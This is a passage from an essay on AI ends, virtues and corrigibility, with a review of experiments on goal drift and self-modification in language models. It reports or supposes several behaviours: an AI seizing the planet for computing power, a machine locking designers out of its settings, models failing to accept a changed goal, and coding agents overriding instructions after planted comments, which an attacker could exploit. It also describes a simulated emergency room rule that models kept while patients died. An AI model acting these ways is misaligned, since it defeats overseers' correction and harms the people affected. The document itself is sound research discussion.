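On this view, revising an end is part of pursuing it. A mathematician's sense of what makes mathematics good develops as she does more of it, like the taste of the student in Callard's music appreciation class. The essay also argues against sorting values into means and ends. If we found that freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, on its account this would be evidence that freedom is valuable in itself, because it belongs to a network of good things that support one another. Someone looking for the smallest possible set of final ends might instead conclude that freedom matters only as a means. Schmidtz's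 circle of survival and things to live for is structured like that network.

The essay argues that this should make machines safer. An AI that wanted to maximise the number of theorems might take over the planet to get more computing power. An AI engaged in mathematics as a practice plausibly wouldn't, because taking over the planet isn't mathematics. The boundary is not so simple, since a mathematician also needs electricity and somewhere to work, so the essay suggests adding a *support practice* to deal with such needs. The term also covers practices that help people with their own practices, as a couples' therapist helps a relationship without being part of it. But an AI might harm outsiders to help the couple or company it supports. The essay proposes that moral virtues could prevent this, and treats them as practices that apply whatever else the agent is doing.

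Corrigibility could be a virtue of this kind. A machine that had its own correctability as a *goal* might lock its designers out of some of its settings to stop them from ever making it less correctable. If it practised corrigibility, it would accept correction even about how correctable it should be. This idea is appealing and avoids the need to calculate an exact bonus, but it still depends on training that reliably produces the virtue and not an imitation of it. The essay argues that virtues should be relatively easy to learn and should withstand the pressures of training, a prediction for experiments to test.

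The formula also has a problem, because cruelty seems to fit it. People who suffer a cruel initiation often inflict it on the next group, so cruelty can reproduce itself by cruel means. Street's coherent Caligula could have a flourishing practice with its own standards of excellence. The formula might help keep a kind agent kind, but it doesn't explain why designers should choose kindness. Judging each step by a practice's current standards also won't prevent a slow decline, since the standards can get worse.

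A reader's comment on The Gradient's *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue* objects that the essay warns against judging a practice by criteria from outside it, but then proposes to give machines virtues that come from human life. The commenter concludes that human virtues may be the best substitute available, since nobody knows what excellence would be for a machine and we can't wait to find out. That seems a reasonable position for a designer, though it means people have again chosen the machine's ends.

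### Goal drift in language models

Experiments can show how firmly a language model keeps an assigned goal. Developers usually state the goal in a *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before anything else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used news articles and emails to press the model towards the other goal, without ever ordering it to switch.

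Arike and colleagues scored each model's drift by how far this pressure reduced the share of its budget that it invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, gave a score of 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, models told to pursue profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling them to ignore everything except their goal reduced the drift considerably. Every model drifted to some degree, though one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

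In another version of the experiment, the models first had to follow a temporary goal, such as making money to spend later on reducing emissions. The longer this phase lasted, the worse they did at returning to their original goal. This resembles the case of the drifter who came to live for her restaurant job. But Arike and colleagues found signs that the models relied more on matching patterns in the text as it grew longer. A model that repeats its own earlier purchases has something like a habit, but it hasn't necessarily acquired a new final end.

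Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that every newer model they tested kept to the goal of maximising profits for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had these models take over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Several others seemed to recognise that goal but didn't pursue it effectively.

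Another of their tests more closely resembles correction from outside. Each model pursued profits for 15 rounds, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually succeeded. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models that failed had overlooked the new prompt or had ignored it because of what they had been doing. These models had resisted pressure to drift fairly well, but they also failed to adopt a legitimate change.

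It isn't obvious that a model should always resist goal drift. In a simulated emergency room, models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying in each round. Most recent models kept to this rule for 45 rounds. They did well by the experiment's standard, but a rationalist about ends would hope for a model that questioned the rule.

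Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that models do sometimes abandon instructions that conflict with values they learned in training. They gave three models that write software a series of 12 tasks, along with an instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction, for instance, was to make a payment service faster by skipping a security check. Comments in the existing code urged the model to do the opposite. Ten runs of each experiment gave these results:

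- GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to skip the check at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it drifted much less.
- GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly obeyed an instruction to export personal data without anonymising it, until the comments mentioned privacy. Both then drifted strongly towards anonymising the data.
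- Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way on privacy. Told to anonymise the data, it sometimes exported full records after reading comments about how useful they would be.

These results look more like re-ranking than habit, because the direction of the drift depends on what the models already favour. An instrumentalist can easily say that the models had several ends and the comments made one of them more prominent, as entering a bar might do for the drinker in Dietrich and List's example. It is less clear that the models were responding to good reasons, because the researchers had made up the comments, including a warning from privacy auditors. An attacker who could edit the code could also change the models' course with false warnings.

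All these experiments measure whether a model follows its instructions, but an instruction may not be one of the model's final ends. If training has mainly given a model the goal of being helpful, then maximising profits was only a way of helping, and the model may have treated the worried emails as evidence about what its users wanted. Drift away from profits would then be a change of means. Menon and colleagues suggest something similar about models that followed a user's request over the system prompt. Their 2026 experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

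### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) studied deliberate changes rather than drift that happens during other tasks. He gave six models a limited form of the power that Bob used to rewrite his own wants. Each model began with an empty system prompt. It could write a new one, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt it or decide to stop. In some runs Stroganov gave the model no goal. In others he told it to make itself happier or better, and let it decide what those words meant. Each model did nine runs, normally with a limit of 20 versions.

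Whether a model stopped depended mostly on which model it was. Stroganov also tested whether a model's changes in the "better" runs were improvements. A judge compared answers written under the old and new prompts without knowing which was which, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better / worse / no reliable difference |
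|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

GPT-4o went through 101 versions in one run that Stroganov deliberately extended. It described its fiftieth version as a "remarkable evolution", but it had mainly replaced adjectives and section labels, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering". These revisions made no real difference, since the judge could never reliably tell the answers apart. The Claude models did better mainly because of their first drafts. Of their six later changes, two made the answer better, two made it worse and two made no discernible difference, so stopping early was probably sensible.

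Some of the changes looked more serious. When told to make itself happier, Grok-4 renamed itself "Lumen" in one run, and GPT-4o stopped describing itself as an AI. But all six models kept returning to a common core of values, including honesty, clarity and curiosity, which remained stable even over 100 revisions. In the 18 runs without an assigned goal, none of the 134 prompts the models wrote contained words associated with domination, manipulation or deception.

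This is evidence about what the models write, not how they behave. Their answers can be inconsistent even when nobody asks them to change. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question in a subjective task five times, and both models gave inconsistent answers to more than half the questions. But the task was to predict which emoji went with a tweet, which reveals little about what either model values.

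The stability that Stroganov found also has a simple explanation. A model could change its system prompt but not the trained network that wrote and judged each version, so whatever training had put into that network stayed fixed. In effect, the experiment supplied the fixed cares that Frankfurt thought people need. A harder test would retrain a model on the principles it had written, let the new model revise them, and repeat the process. *Living constitutions* leaves repeated training runs for later research because they would take a good deal of work.
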